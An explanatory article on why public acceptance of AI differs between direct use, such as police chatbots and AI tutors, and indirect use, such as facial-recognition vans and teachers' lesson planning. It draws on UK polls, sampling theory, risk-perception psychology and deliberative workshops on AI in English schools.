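# Why public acceptance of AI depends on who interacts with it, and what that means for rules on its use

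## Direct use, indirect use and how acceptance is measured

Public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) means what people say they support, tolerate or feel comfortable with when a school, hospital, police force or company uses AI. Researchers measure it with surveys and experiments, and it varies widely between uses, even among the same people. For *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* (2026), the polling company Ipsos interviewed 970 adults in England and Wales online on 5 February 2026. Of these, 64% supported and 17% opposed a government plan for 40 vans that scan faces in town centres and high-crime areas to pick out wanted criminals. When the same people were asked about a police chatbot giving the first reply to a non-urgent enquiry, 57% said they would feel uncomfortable and 25% comfortable.

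One explanation is that people accept AI when a professional uses it and dislike having to deal with it themselves. Polls about schools and health care often fit this explanation. But the vans and the chatbot differ in other ways too. The vans look for criminals, while the chatbot handles things like case updates. An officer looks at what the camera flags before approaching anyone, whereas the chatbot's reply goes straight to the enquirer and replaces a person's. The right rule depends on which difference explains the gap in acceptance. If people mind contact with the machine, it makes sense to let only staff use it. If they mind losing the human, a chatbot with a quick route to a person might be fine, and a staff-only rule would address the wrong problem.

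### Who deals with the system, and who decides

*Direct use* means that a member of the public, such as a pupil, patient or caller, exchanges information with the AI system themselves. In *indirect use*, a professional or organisation operates the system and the public encounters only its results. An *affected person* is someone about whom the system produces a result or decision, whether or not they interact with it. *Human review* means that a person checks the output before it takes effect and can change or reject it. An *autonomous decision* takes effect without that check.

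These terms answer separate questions, as four ordinary cases show.

| Situation | Direct or indirect use | Affected person | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher plans a lesson with AI | Indirect: only the teacher deals with the system | Usually nobody, since the plan is about photosynthesis and not about a pupil | Yes: the teacher reads and edits the plan before class |
| A pupil works with an AI tutor | Direct | The pupil, whenever the tutor judges an answer or picks the next exercise | Usually none before the reply appears |
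| A police camera scans a passer-by | Indirect: the police operate it | Everyone whose face the camera compares with the list | An officer checks a match before acting on it |
| An AI takes an emergency call and decides whether to send officers | Direct | The caller, and anyone the caller is ringing about | None: the decision is autonomous |

In this table, indirect use happens to go with human review and direct use with its absence, but other combinations are possible. A caller could describe a burglary to an AI while a human dispatcher reads the summary and decides whether to send a patrol car, which would be direct use with human review. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a factory worker whose pay for each shift is set by an algorithm, with nobody checking the result. The example is in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026),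 its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law. The worker doesn't interact with the system, so this is indirect use without human review.

Human review is also easier to claim than to do. The ICO wants the reviewer to look at every case before the decision applies, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and weigh the relevant data. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed, and human involvement in designing the system does not count either. The *Data Protection Act 2018*, in its provisions on police data, similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act also provides for a person to step in after an automated decision if the affected person asks. This is a remedy rather than human review because the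 decision has already taken effect, and it would be little help to an emergency caller whose patrol car never came.

Police facial recognition counts as indirect use under the definitions, because the police operate the camera and passers-by don't type or say anything to it. Yet it acts on passers-by, who never chose to deal with it. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, refers to identifying people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance". Someone who dislikes a chatbot can close the window and go to a police station, but a passer-by can only avoid the camera by taking another street, if she knows it is there. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a UK Home Office survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, found that 17% said they would consider avoiding an area with live facial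 recognition or spend less time there, and another 4% would stay away completely.

Polls about the camera vans help distinguish two explanations that often go together. The vans should poll well if people dislike direct contact with AI, and badly if people dislike AI they cannot refuse, since being imposed on is part of what psychologists of risk call dread. The vans do poll well, which is some evidence for the contact explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because catching criminals is a popular purpose and may outweigh the lack of choice.

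### What a poll can and cannot show

An opinion poll estimates how many people in a population hold a view at a given moment. Its quality depends first on who answers. For a *probability sample*, researchers select at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all postal addresses, so they know each address's chance of selection. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for a small reward. The polling company sets quotas or weights the answers so that the panel resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region.

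In *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, the US-based Pew Research Center compared three opt-in samples with three random samples on 28 facts that it could check against official data. The random samples missed the true figure by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the opt-in samples missed by about 11 points. Pew attributed much of this error to "bogus respondents" who say yes to nearly everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents answered yes to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the random samples.

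Such errors can reverse a finding. A 2025 Bible Society report used YouGov polls to argue that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% to 12% between 2018 and 2024. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026) pointed out that the British Social Attitudes survey, which draws addresses at random, showed a fall from 12% to 9% of adults in Britain over the same years. YouGov later traced the fault to apparently fraudulent responses, according to *No revival in sight* (2026) by NatCen, which publishes the British Social Attitudes findings, and the Bible Society withdrew the report. Pew also cites the political scientist Sean Westwood, who showed that language models can fill in opt-in surveys under many invented identities and get past the fraud checks.

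Most studies of public opinion on AI use opt-in samples, which are weaker than probability samples. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined a database of AI opinion studies from 2014 to 2023. Of the 112 studies that could be sorted by sampling method, 18% used probability samples, 39% used opt-in samples with quotas or adjustments, and 43% used opt-in samples with neither. Online surveys made up 91% of studies, and they are poorly suited to measuring what people who avoid computers think of AI.

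Survey figures also vary by chance. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the usual margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A range this far either side of the survey figure would contain the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100. For 64% of 970 people, the margin is about 3 points. Weighting widens it. The Home Office survey had 3,920 respondents but, after weighting, only the precision of a random sample of 2,706, so its margin on a figure of 64% is about 1.8 points rather than 1.5. Margins are much wider for small subgroups. Only 54 people in the Ipsos poll lived in Wales, which gives a margin of about 13 points, so a Welsh figure 10 points below the total does not show that Wales is different.

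The formula assumes random selection and accounts only for chance error. The Home Office and Ipsos asked almost the same question, whether people support or oppose police use of facial recognition overall. The Home Office surveyed a random sample in January 2025 and found 64% support and 11% opposition. Thirteen months later, Ipsos (2026) found 57% and 19%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that size. Opinion may have become less favourable in the meantime. The Home Office also included people over 75, and older people are more supportive of the technology. The sampling methods may also differ, since Ipsos describes its sample as representative and weighted the answers but does not mention random selection in its technical note. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A seven-point difference is large when ranking two similar uses of AI, but small compared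 with the gap between 64% support for the vans and 25% comfort with the chatbot.

### Support, comfort and trust

Comparing those two numbers also has a weakness, because they measure different things. Ipsos asked whether people would support or oppose the vans, but how comfortable or uncomfortable they would feel with the chatbot. Support is a judgement about what the police should do for everyone, while comfort is a feeling about one's own situation. Someone can think a chatbot is a sensible way to free up officers and still hate the idea of typing to it.

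The rest of the wording also widens the gap between the answers. The van question mentions the benefit ("to identify wanted criminals"), and the chatbot question mentions the loss ("rather than a person"). The size of this effect is unknown for the chatbot, but the Ipsos results hint at it for the vans. Among the same respondents, 57% supported police facial recognition in general, and 64% supported the vans when the question mentioned wanted criminals.

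Measured acceptance also depends on which answers are counted as acceptance. In the Home Office survey, 59% thought it always or usually acceptable for police to scan passing faces for suspects. Including those who said "sometimes" raises the figure to 88%. Both figures are correct, so campaigners on either side could choose the one that supports their case.

Trust is a separate measure, since it concerns how an institution will behave. In an article for the University of Reading, the psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray reported a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales. Almost 80% were comfortable with police using facial recognition to look for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted the police to use it responsibly. In 2020, the figures for a UK-wide sample were 79% and 63%. Trust fell by about eight points while comfort barely changed, which suggests that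 the two questions measure different things.

Surveys on AI rarely ask about feelings. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 88% of questions dealt with what people know or believe, 4% with emotions and 7% with behaviour. They add that supporting a use of AI does not show that someone intends to use it. This distinction especially affects comparisons of direct and indirect use, because asking about a doctor's software encourages people to give an opinion on policy, while asking about a chatbot encourages them to imagine using it themselves.

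### Deliberation and experiments

Most people have given police chatbots very little thought, so a poll collects their first reaction. *Deliberative research* is meant to get past that reaction. Participants hear evidence, question experts and discuss the issue before they give their views. For Science & Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication*, 58 members of the public did this in online and in-person workshops. Each participant in a UK government dialogue on AI skills spent about 13.5 hours on it. Ohio State University (2024) surveyed people before and after events on policing policy, then weighted the answers to estimate what the whole country would think if everyone could deliberate.

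This method is good at showing people's reasons and the conditions they attach to their consent. It is poor at estimating percentages, since a sample of 58 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points even if it were chosen at random. The organisers also choose the experts and the reading material. After 13 hours on the subject, participants are no longer much like the people who will encounter the chatbot without that preparation.

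Neither method isolates causes, so researchers use a *vignette experiment*, in which they write a short description of a situation, vary its details at random and compare respondents' answers. For example, the description might be of a call to the police about a stolen bicycle. Half the respondents read that an AI speaks to the caller, and half that a human call handler does and types the details into the AI. Separately, half read that an officer checks the AI's recommendation, and half that it takes effect at once. Because the four resulting versions are assigned at random, the groups differ on average only in the text they read. The average difference in answers between the "AI speaks" and "handler speaks" versions is then the effect of direct use, with human review held equal. Researchers can also test whether the two factors interact, for instance if people stop minding the AI's voice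 once they know an officer checks its work.

In the Home Office survey, by contrast, all respondents rated the same four scenarios. Slightly more of them found it at least sometimes acceptable to scan crowds for vulnerable people (91%) than for suspects (88%). This gap can't be attributed to the purpose of the scan alone, because only the suspect scenario has an officer reviewing the match before approaching.

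Vignettes also have limits, because respondents judge a written description rather than an experience, and fill in what it omits. If they assume that an AI without review is also cheap and careless, the measured effect of missing review will include the effect of that assumption.

### Acceptance, acceptability and deployment governance

All these methods measure acceptance, meaning what people say they accept. No survey can establish *acceptability*, which is whether a use is justified. A majority may welcome a system that treats a minority unfairly, or reject one that would save lives. Moesker, Pesch and Doorn (2024), in *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability*, a review of research on energy technologies, find this distinction in the ethics of technology but note that many researchers use the two words interchangeably or leave them undefined. They also repeat a warning against confusing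 acceptance with support, since people put up with things they do not want. The Home Office calls its percentages "acceptability", but in the ethical sense they measure acceptance. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, the philosopher Behnam Taebi argues that governing risky technology well requires an analysis of both.

*Deployment governance* is the set of rules and practices that determine which AI systems may be used, by whom and on what conditions. It includes laws, regulators' guidance, a school's policy on chatbots and an AI company's terms for its customers. How far public acceptance should shape it is disputed. For British policing, a Home Office factsheet lists a national AI strategy, a playbook for forces that want to adopt AI, and a consultation, opened in December 2025, on a new legal framework for biometrics and facial recognition. The EU's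 AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system, deployers, who use it in their work, and affected persons. A police force is a deployer whether it uses a camera van or a chatbot, so a rule for deployers needs further provisions if it is to treat people filmed by the camera differently from people who use the chatbot.

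## What makes a technology feel risky

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some technologies alarm people more than others that do greater harm. Their main tool is the *psychometric paradigm*, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities so researchers can find which qualities correlate with perceived risk. Two of these qualities are whether people choose a risk and whether they can control it. Both help distinguish using an AI system yourself from having a professional use one on you.

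### Asking people how safe is safe enough

The research began with a practical question about how safe power stations, cars and aircraft need to be. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to answer it with statistics. He compared the deaths per hour of exposure to an activity with its benefit in money, and assumed that society accepted whatever balance it had reached over the years. He estimated that people accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about a thousand times as great as involuntary risks that bring the same benefit.

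Starr's method only works if people are content with the risks they live with. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 76 people whether they were. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, and their husbands. In half of their judgements, they wanted the activity they were judging to be safer than it was, which counts against Starr's assumption.

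Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. They kept the original wording almost throughout, and the task took about 90 minutes:

1. The researchers chose 30 activities and technologies, ranging from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power.
2. One group judged only the risk of dying from each item, and another group judged only its benefit to society. Participants ranked the items, gave the lowest a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial.
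3. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50, and the group that had judged risk wanted them 7.9 times safer, so their acceptable level was 50 ÷ 7.9, or 6.3.
4. Everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, whether skill or care can prevent the harm, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, whether it inspires gut-level dread, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.
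5. The researchers averaged the ratings, which left nine numbers for each hazard.

Much of the information in those nine numbers overlaps. In 2013, hazards that people dreaded tended to be ones they thought fatal when something went wrong (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match). The newer a hazard seemed, the less participants thought the people exposed to it understood it (0.86). *Factor analysis* uses this overlap to replace the nine qualities with a smaller number of underlying ones. With two factors, the average rating $x_{hq}$ of hazard *h* on quality *q* is approximately

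$$x_{hq} \approx a_q D_h + b_q U_h$$

where $D_h$ and $U_h$ are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and $a_q$ and $b_q$ (the *loadings*) show how strongly the quality reflects each factor. The researchers start with only the ratings and look for the scores and loadings that best reproduce them.

Researchers have to use their judgement to name the factors. Fischhoff and colleagues called one *dread*, because it combined catastrophic harm, certain death and gut-level fear. They called the other *unknown risk*, because it combined risks that were new, delayed, poorly understood and involuntary. In the 2013 data, involuntariness and lack of control both contributed more strongly to dread than they had in 1978. Someone who says a technology is "imposed on us" may therefore be expressing something close to fear, as well as objecting to how it was introduced.

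The table gives some average ratings from 2013. Ratings of the qualities run from 1 to 7, and perceived risk is on the open-ended scale that starts at 10.

| Hazard | Involuntary | Controllable | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 29 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 50 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 34 |
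| X-rays | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Surgery | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 45 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 64 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, but people see X-rays as a familiar tool used by doctors and rate nuclear power near the bad end of almost every scale of perceived risk.

In the review *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) reported that dread was the factor most closely tied to perceived risk. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced and strictly regulated. Experts' judgements of risk were tied much less to dread and more closely to the expected number of deaths.

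The order in which people ranked risks in 2013 closely matched the order in 1978 (a rank correlation of 0.83), but the link between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it weakened. In 1978 the two correlated at 0.75 among people who had first judged benefits and 0.66 among those who had first judged risks. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too low to distinguish from chance. Participants gave handguns the highest perceived risk of all, yet on average considered that risk about acceptable. The 2013 answers on acceptable risk are not very reliable, though. Participants who had judged risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, which is hard to reconcile with their answer on handguns, and there were only 33 of them. Still, a public that finds some use of AI risky may not want a rule against it.

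### Feelings about a technology, and trust in whoever runs it

People often judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it, rather than weighing each separately. Psychologists call this shortcut the *affect heuristic*. The more people like a technology, the more useful and the safer they tend to think it is. Ali Alhakami and Slovic described this inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit in 1994. In a later experiment, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues found that it became stronger when people had to answer quickly. They also found that information about one changed judgements of the other. For example, people who read that a technology had large benefits could come to think it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks.

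If the same happens with AI, a survey question that mentions catching "wanted criminals" may both remind people of a benefit and make the cameras feel safer.

Neither the 1978 study nor its replication found a relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 hazards. This may be because different people rated risk and benefit, so one person's liking for motorcycles could not affect both scores. The tendency to see less risk where one sees more benefit seems to come mostly from how individuals form opinions, so it is likely to appear when the same person rates both, as in the main AI studies.

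Trust matters most when people can't assess a technology themselves. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that people who trusted the authorities managing a hazard tended to see less risk and more benefit in it, but mainly for hazards they knew little about. Few patients can check a diagnostic algorithm, so they have to judge the hospital. Approval of a tool can also exceed trust in its operator, as it did for police facial recognition in the University of Reading survey.

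### How people rate AI

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 1,100 people in Germany rated scenarios of what AI might do or cause within ten years. The 71 scenarios included driving cars, being funny and destroying humanity. Each participant rated a random 15, so each scenario received about 230 ratings. Participants used six-point scales to rate how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and how positive or negative they found it overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a range from −100 to +100.

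On average, participants rated the scenarios at +35 for risk, −5 for usefulness and −20 overall. These averages depend heavily on which scenarios were included, so comparisons between scenarios are more informative. The list includes misuse by criminals and AI deciding about people's deaths. How likely participants thought a scenario was had almost no relation to how much they liked it.

The researchers then used *regression*, which estimates how much each of several measures contributes to an outcome when the others stay the same. They estimated

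$$\text{overall rating} \approx 0.710 \times \text{usefulness} - 0.504 \times \text{risk}$$

plus a small constant. The numbers 0.710 and −0.504 are *coefficients*. Take two scenarios that people find equally risky, one of them 10 points more useful than the other. The more useful one should score about 7 points higher overall. If the two are equally useful and one is 10 points riskier, the riskier one should score about 5 points lower. An extra 10 points of usefulness therefore makes up for about 14 points of risk.

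(One table in the paper labels its coefficients as standardised, which would mean that they count in standard deviations instead of points. The published correlations imply standardised values of about 0.67 and −0.45, so the reading in points fits better. Usefulness counts for more on either reading.)

AI that carries out medical diagnoses scored 32.3 for usefulness and 20.9 for risk. From those scores, the formula predicts an overall rating of about +14, close to the actual rating of +16. Across the 71 scenarios, risk and usefulness together explain 96.4% of the variation in overall ratings.

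That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Participants answered three similar questions in a row about the same short sentence, so one feeling about it could have driven all three answers. The regression can't show whether people like a use of AI because it seems useful or call it useful because they like it. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) also found that the perceived social value and social risk of AI pull in opposite directions. Improving the benefits may well be a good way to win acceptance, as Brauner and colleagues suggest, but the coefficients alone don't prove it. Participants also didn't rate dread, novelty or control, so the study uses the method of the psychometric paradigm without testing its two factors.

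The ratings of individual scenarios are more useful for comparing direct and indirect use.

| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Risk | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | −5.9 | 25.9 | 18.1 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| prevents crimes | 15.3 | 25.1 | 11.5 |
| teaches students | 26.9 | 9.2 | −12.4 |
| decides on medical treatments | 45.9 | 5.8 | −15.1 |
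| supervises our behaviour in public | 45.8 | 4.1 | −21.9 |
| decides who gets an important financial loan | 42.1 | −13.4 | −32.9 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 58.0 | −29.7 | −45.5 |

An AI conversation partner for old people involves direct use, and it had the second-highest overall rating of the 71 scenarios. An AI that hires and fires people scored 64 points lower, even though an employer would operate it and the worker might never interact with it. But teaching also involves direct use, and its rating was negative. Scenarios with the verb "decides" got low ratings in medicine, money and work. The scenario statements are too short to support firm conclusions. For example, "carries out medical diagnoses" leaves open whether a doctor checks the result. Even so, when participants had to choose one priority for governing AI, 45.3% chose human control and supervision,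 compared with 13.0% for transparency, the next most popular choice.

A network of cameras might both prevent crimes and supervise people's behaviour in public, but the sentence describing the goal ("prevents crimes") scored 33 points higher than the one describing the means ("supervises our behaviour in public").

### Experts and everyone else

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 119 academic AI researchers with those of the 1,100 Germans on the same 71 scenarios. The researchers rated AI as less risky (+19 against +35 for the public) and more useful (+15 against −5), and their overall rating was less negative (−4 against −20).

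The public and the experts also weighed risk and benefit differently. In an analysis that used one average for each person instead of one for each scenario, the coefficients were 0.703 for usefulness and −0.361 for risk among the public, and 0.623 and −0.195 among the experts. Experts who saw more risk in AI still valued it less, but the effect was about half as strong as among the public. This difference matters when a company's own staff decide what the public will tolerate, because they may discount the risks that bother their users most.

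Experts were less worried than the public about self-driving cars, rating their risk at −11 against +36, but more worried about an AI that "knows everything about me" (+74 against +61). The expert sample has weaknesses. The team invited about 450 researchers through their own networks and public email lists, and 77 of the 119 analysed were from Germany. People who build AI may also see its risks differently from people who study it.

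### Generative AI next to malware and phishing

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) measured dread and unknown risk in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. Participants rated seven digital hazards from 1 to 7 on overall risk and on nine qualities much like those used in 1978. Five qualities, including lack of control and involuntariness, made up the dread score, and the other four made up the score for unknown risk.

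Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was the least understood hazard. It scored 4.50 for unknown risk, and the next highest, sharing information on social media, scored 3.56. Its dread score of 4.39 was close to those of phishing (4.25) and the theft of login details (4.47). But participants rated its overall risk at only 3.94, far below phishing (6.14) and stolen logins (6.34), and only ordinary internet browsing scored lower. This does not fit a simple reading of the theory, in which a hazard that people both dread and fail to understand should seem very risky.

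The list of hazards probably explains part of this. Phishing and identity theft are crimes, while the questionnaire introduced generative AI as a tool that makes content, with ChatGPT as an example. People choose to use ChatGPT, but they don't choose to be victims of these crimes. Feeling that a technology is poorly understood was also almost unrelated to finding it risky. For generative AI, the correlation was −0.05, compared with 0.47 for dread. If this result holds more widely, explaining how a system works might make it more familiar without making people much more willing to accept it. The sample was small and included only workers who use digital tools, and an IT company that employs one of the researchers funded the study.

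### What the averages hide

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, was the psychometric paradigm's most persistent critic. In a 2000 review, he argued that qualities such as dread and novelty explain only about a fifth of the differences between individuals' risk judgements. The classic studies reported much larger figures because they correlated group averages.

Averaging ratings across people removes nearly all the disagreement between them and leaves the differences between scenarios. Individual risk ratings in the German study varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 56 points on a scale from −100 to +100, but the average of 230 such ratings has a standard error of less than 4 points. A model can therefore explain almost everything about the averages while explaining little about why one patient welcomes a chatbot and another hates it.

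The Italian figures agree with Sjöberg. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure explains in another. For generative AI, dread explains 22% (0.47²) of the differences between workers in perceived risk, compared with 7% for social media sharing.

Defenders of the paradigm can reply that it was built to explain why people fear nuclear power more than X-rays, and that averages are the right data for that question. This is a good reply when the aim is to write rules, because a regulator deciding whether to permit a use of AI needs to understand how uses differ. The reply is much weaker for a hospital that wants to know how many of its patients will refuse to talk to a chatbot.

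The 2025 comparison of experts and public does not answer Sjöberg, even though its data are for individuals and its model explains 82% of the variation among the public. Each individual's score is an average over 15 scenarios, and the model predicts how positively people feel about AI, whereas Sjöberg wanted to know how risky they think something is, and why. The dread factor has a similar problem. "Likely to be fatal" is close to what most people mean by "risky", so we would expect one to predict the other.

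Averages can also combine groups with quite different views. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used a statistical analysis of answers from 5,255 US adults to sort them into four groups. The largest was "Concerned Pragmatists", at 42.8%, and another 29.1% were in the "Extreme Alarm" group. People who worried more about AI also tended to rate dangers on local roads, such as speeding, as more serious, so some of what looks like a reaction to AI is a general tendency to worry. In the German study, age, gender and familiarity with technology explained only about 6% of the differences in perceived risk between people.

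Sjöberg's other main objection concerns morality. In his work on nuclear waste, attitudes and moral values mattered more than beliefs about the hazard. Someone may think an AI judge would make fewer mistakes than a human one and still think it wrong for a machine to send a person to prison. Asking how risky the AI judge is would not address this moral objection. The same may be true of patients who want a human to tell them bad news.

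### What this predicts for direct and indirect use

If choice and control were all that mattered, people should prefer using AI themselves to having someone else use it on them. A pupil who opens an AI tutor at home has chosen it, can see each reply and can stop at any time. A job applicant screened by an AI filter has not chosen it, may not know about it and has no chance to correct it. If the stakes and benefits were equal, the tutor should worry people less than the filter. This is the opposite of the simple claim that people accept AI more easily when a professional uses it.

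Direct use should be harder to tolerate when a chatbot replaces a person. Suppose a police force closes its phone enquiry line and sends everyone to a chatbot. The caller still types the questions herself, but she has lost two things that made direct use easy to tolerate, because she no longer chooses it and can't ask for a human when it misunderstands her. People should object much less to the same chatbot if the phone line stays open. The Ipsos question described a chatbot replying "rather than a person", so it tested only the first arrangement.

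Control also has two meanings that are easy to confuse: being able to stop using a technology and being able to avoid harm from it. The 1978 scale used the second meaning, whether a person could avoid harm through "personal skill or diligence". By that standard, a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain has less control than the doctor who uses the same system. The patient can close the window at any time, but she is less likely than the doctor to recognise a dangerous answer. Indirect use can therefore feel safer because a competent person can catch errors before they cause harm, provided that people trust that person and that he does check.

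Attitudes to flying suggest that people can be comfortable without any control of their own when a trained professional has it. Participants in 2013 thought that passengers on commercial flights had much less control than people exposed to the risks of motor vehicles, and they dreaded flying more. Yet they wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer, and said that commercial flights could be slightly riskier than they were. Those answers are rough, for the reasons that apply to skiing and handguns, and the difference may partly reflect the fact that planes are safer than cars.

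Whether people prefer to use AI directly or through a professional probably depends on the stakes. When a mistake would do little harm, as with a practice exercise or a question about opening hours, people should care most about being free to use the system or leave it, and should accept using it directly. When a mistake could kill someone or put them in prison, they should care more about having a competent person who can catch it, and should prefer to have a professional use the system. Police cameras don't fit this account easily, because they are imposed on people and still popular. A popular purpose may outweigh the lack of choice, which would fit the German ratings, in which usefulness counted for more than risk. Testing this explanation requires comparing cases in which purpose, stakes and human review differ, beginning with schools, where a teacher and a pupil may use the same tool.

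## Schools: teachers using AI and pupils using AI

*Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education* (2024) is the study of schools that best fits the idea that people object to direct use in itself. It reports on workshops that the research company Thinks Insight & Strategy held in February and March 2024 with 72 parents and 36 pupils aged 11 to 18 from Birmingham, Bristol and Newcastle in England. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the workshops with the Department for Education and published the findings. Participants were largely comfortable with teachers using AI but more hesitant about pupils using it themselves.

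### What parents and pupils in England decided

All 36 pupils attended a six-hour session in person with 36 of the parents. The other 36 parents joined two online sessions of two hours each, a week apart. Every group went through three stages:

1. *Inform.* Participants learned how machine learning works and watched developers explain educational tools. Those who attended in person also tried one on a tablet.
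2. *Debate.* They watched videos in which a minister, officials and education specialists described benefits and risks, and then discussed them.
3. *Decide.* They considered possible uses of AI, compared views and set out the conditions they wanted.

DSIT describes the results with words like "most" and "many", not percentages. Percentages would mean little anyway, because exactly half of the parents were excited about AI and half were sceptical or worried, which looks like a quota that the recruiters set. The workshops are more useful for showing why people held their views.

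Participants liked teachers using AI because it could cut paperwork, produce class materials and speed up feedback, leaving teachers more time for pupils. Some assumed that pupils would get more contact time, though they weren't clear whether that meant longer in school. Describing AI as "helping" or "assisting" the teacher also reassured parents.

Most of the worries about pupils using AI concerned what it might displace. Parents and pupils wanted children to learn from people, and pupils who remembered the Covid lockdowns were especially keen on face-to-face time. They also feared that pupils would rely on AI and never learn to write or do maths without it. One pupil in Bristol pointed out that nobody wants a dentist who did all their homework with AI and knows nothing. Parents of younger children also worried about harmful content, mainly if the child was using the tool alone. Guaranteed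 hours with a teacher would address the worry about contact, and adult supervision would address much of the worry about content, without keeping pupils away from AI.

Participants' verdicts on particular uses don't follow the line between direct and indirect use either.

| Use of AI | Direct or indirect use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Creating lesson plans, class tests and class materials | Indirect | Acceptable |
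| Giving feedback on pupils' work, marking classwork and class tests | Indirect | Acceptable |
| Helping teachers decide what support a pupil needs | Indirect | Unsure |
| Personal tutor chatbot | Direct | Unsure |
| Marking exams | Indirect | Unacceptable |

The only use that participants rejected outright was AI marking exams, where the pupil never interacts with the AI. They said a wrong exam mark could damage a child's prospects. Those stakes can explain why they rejected AI marking outright for exams but not for class tests, although the two tasks are almost the same. Loss of human contact can't explain it, because the examiners who mark public exams in England have usually never met the pupil. Elsewhere, participants asked for teachers or outside markers to check any exam that AI had marked, so some of them may have objected only to AI deciding the final mark.

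The tutor chatbot appealed to many people at first. One parent compared it to giving each child their own teaching assistant. Participants became less enthusiastic when they thought about how much data the tutor would need and whether anyone would be watching. Some also thought of customer service chatbots, which they had found bad at understanding individual situations. Those who could accept personalised tools wanted a teacher to approve and monitor them, clear information about the pupil's data, and parents' permission beforehand.

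Participants also wanted people to check whatever AI produced in schools, and every school to have the same tested tools, so that richer schools didn't get better ones. They trusted AI more in maths and science, where answers are easier to check, than in English or art. They thought pupils should mostly not use it directly until secondary school, which starts at 11. Pupils tended to put the minimum age at 11 or 13, while many parents thought that a child could not meaningfully agree to use it before 16.

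That disagreement counts against the idea that people dislike dealing with AI themselves. The pupils, who would have to deal with it, were more relaxed than their parents about both the age limit and sharing data. The parents were judging on a child's behalf, so their hesitation seems to come more from protectiveness than from a dislike of chatbots.

### How views moved, and who moved them

Most participants were sceptical at first. When they heard "AI in education", they were more likely to picture children talking to machines, or machines replacing teachers, than a teacher planning a lesson with AI. Once they learned about tools for teachers, they found uses of AI they could support. Explanations also eased some fears. For example, some pupils who thought AI would give their essays to other pupils to copy were reassured to hear that each essay would be one among millions. But as participants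 learned more about machine learning, more of them questioned the quality of the data behind it. DSIT concluded that opinions were not yet fixed.

Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a group that works on how communities can govern data, questioned how much of this was deliberation. In *What do public attitudes to AI in education teach us about technology* (2024), she pointed out that participants saw the experts only on video and could not question them. Participants heard from no ordinary teachers, teaching unions or children's digital rights groups. The six speakers included a minister, two officials and a manager from Faculty, an AI company that the Department for Education was also paying to test a feedback tool. The one talk devoted to risks covered data protection, privacy and intellectual property.

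Tennison thinks the exercise was closer to market research, which helps a government present a policy it already favours. Some passages read to her as though facilitators had challenged people's concerns until they changed their minds. She also objected to a government press release that described parents as wanting teachers to use generative AI. The organisers had asked which uses, if any, parents would be comfortable with, not what they would most like schools to change.

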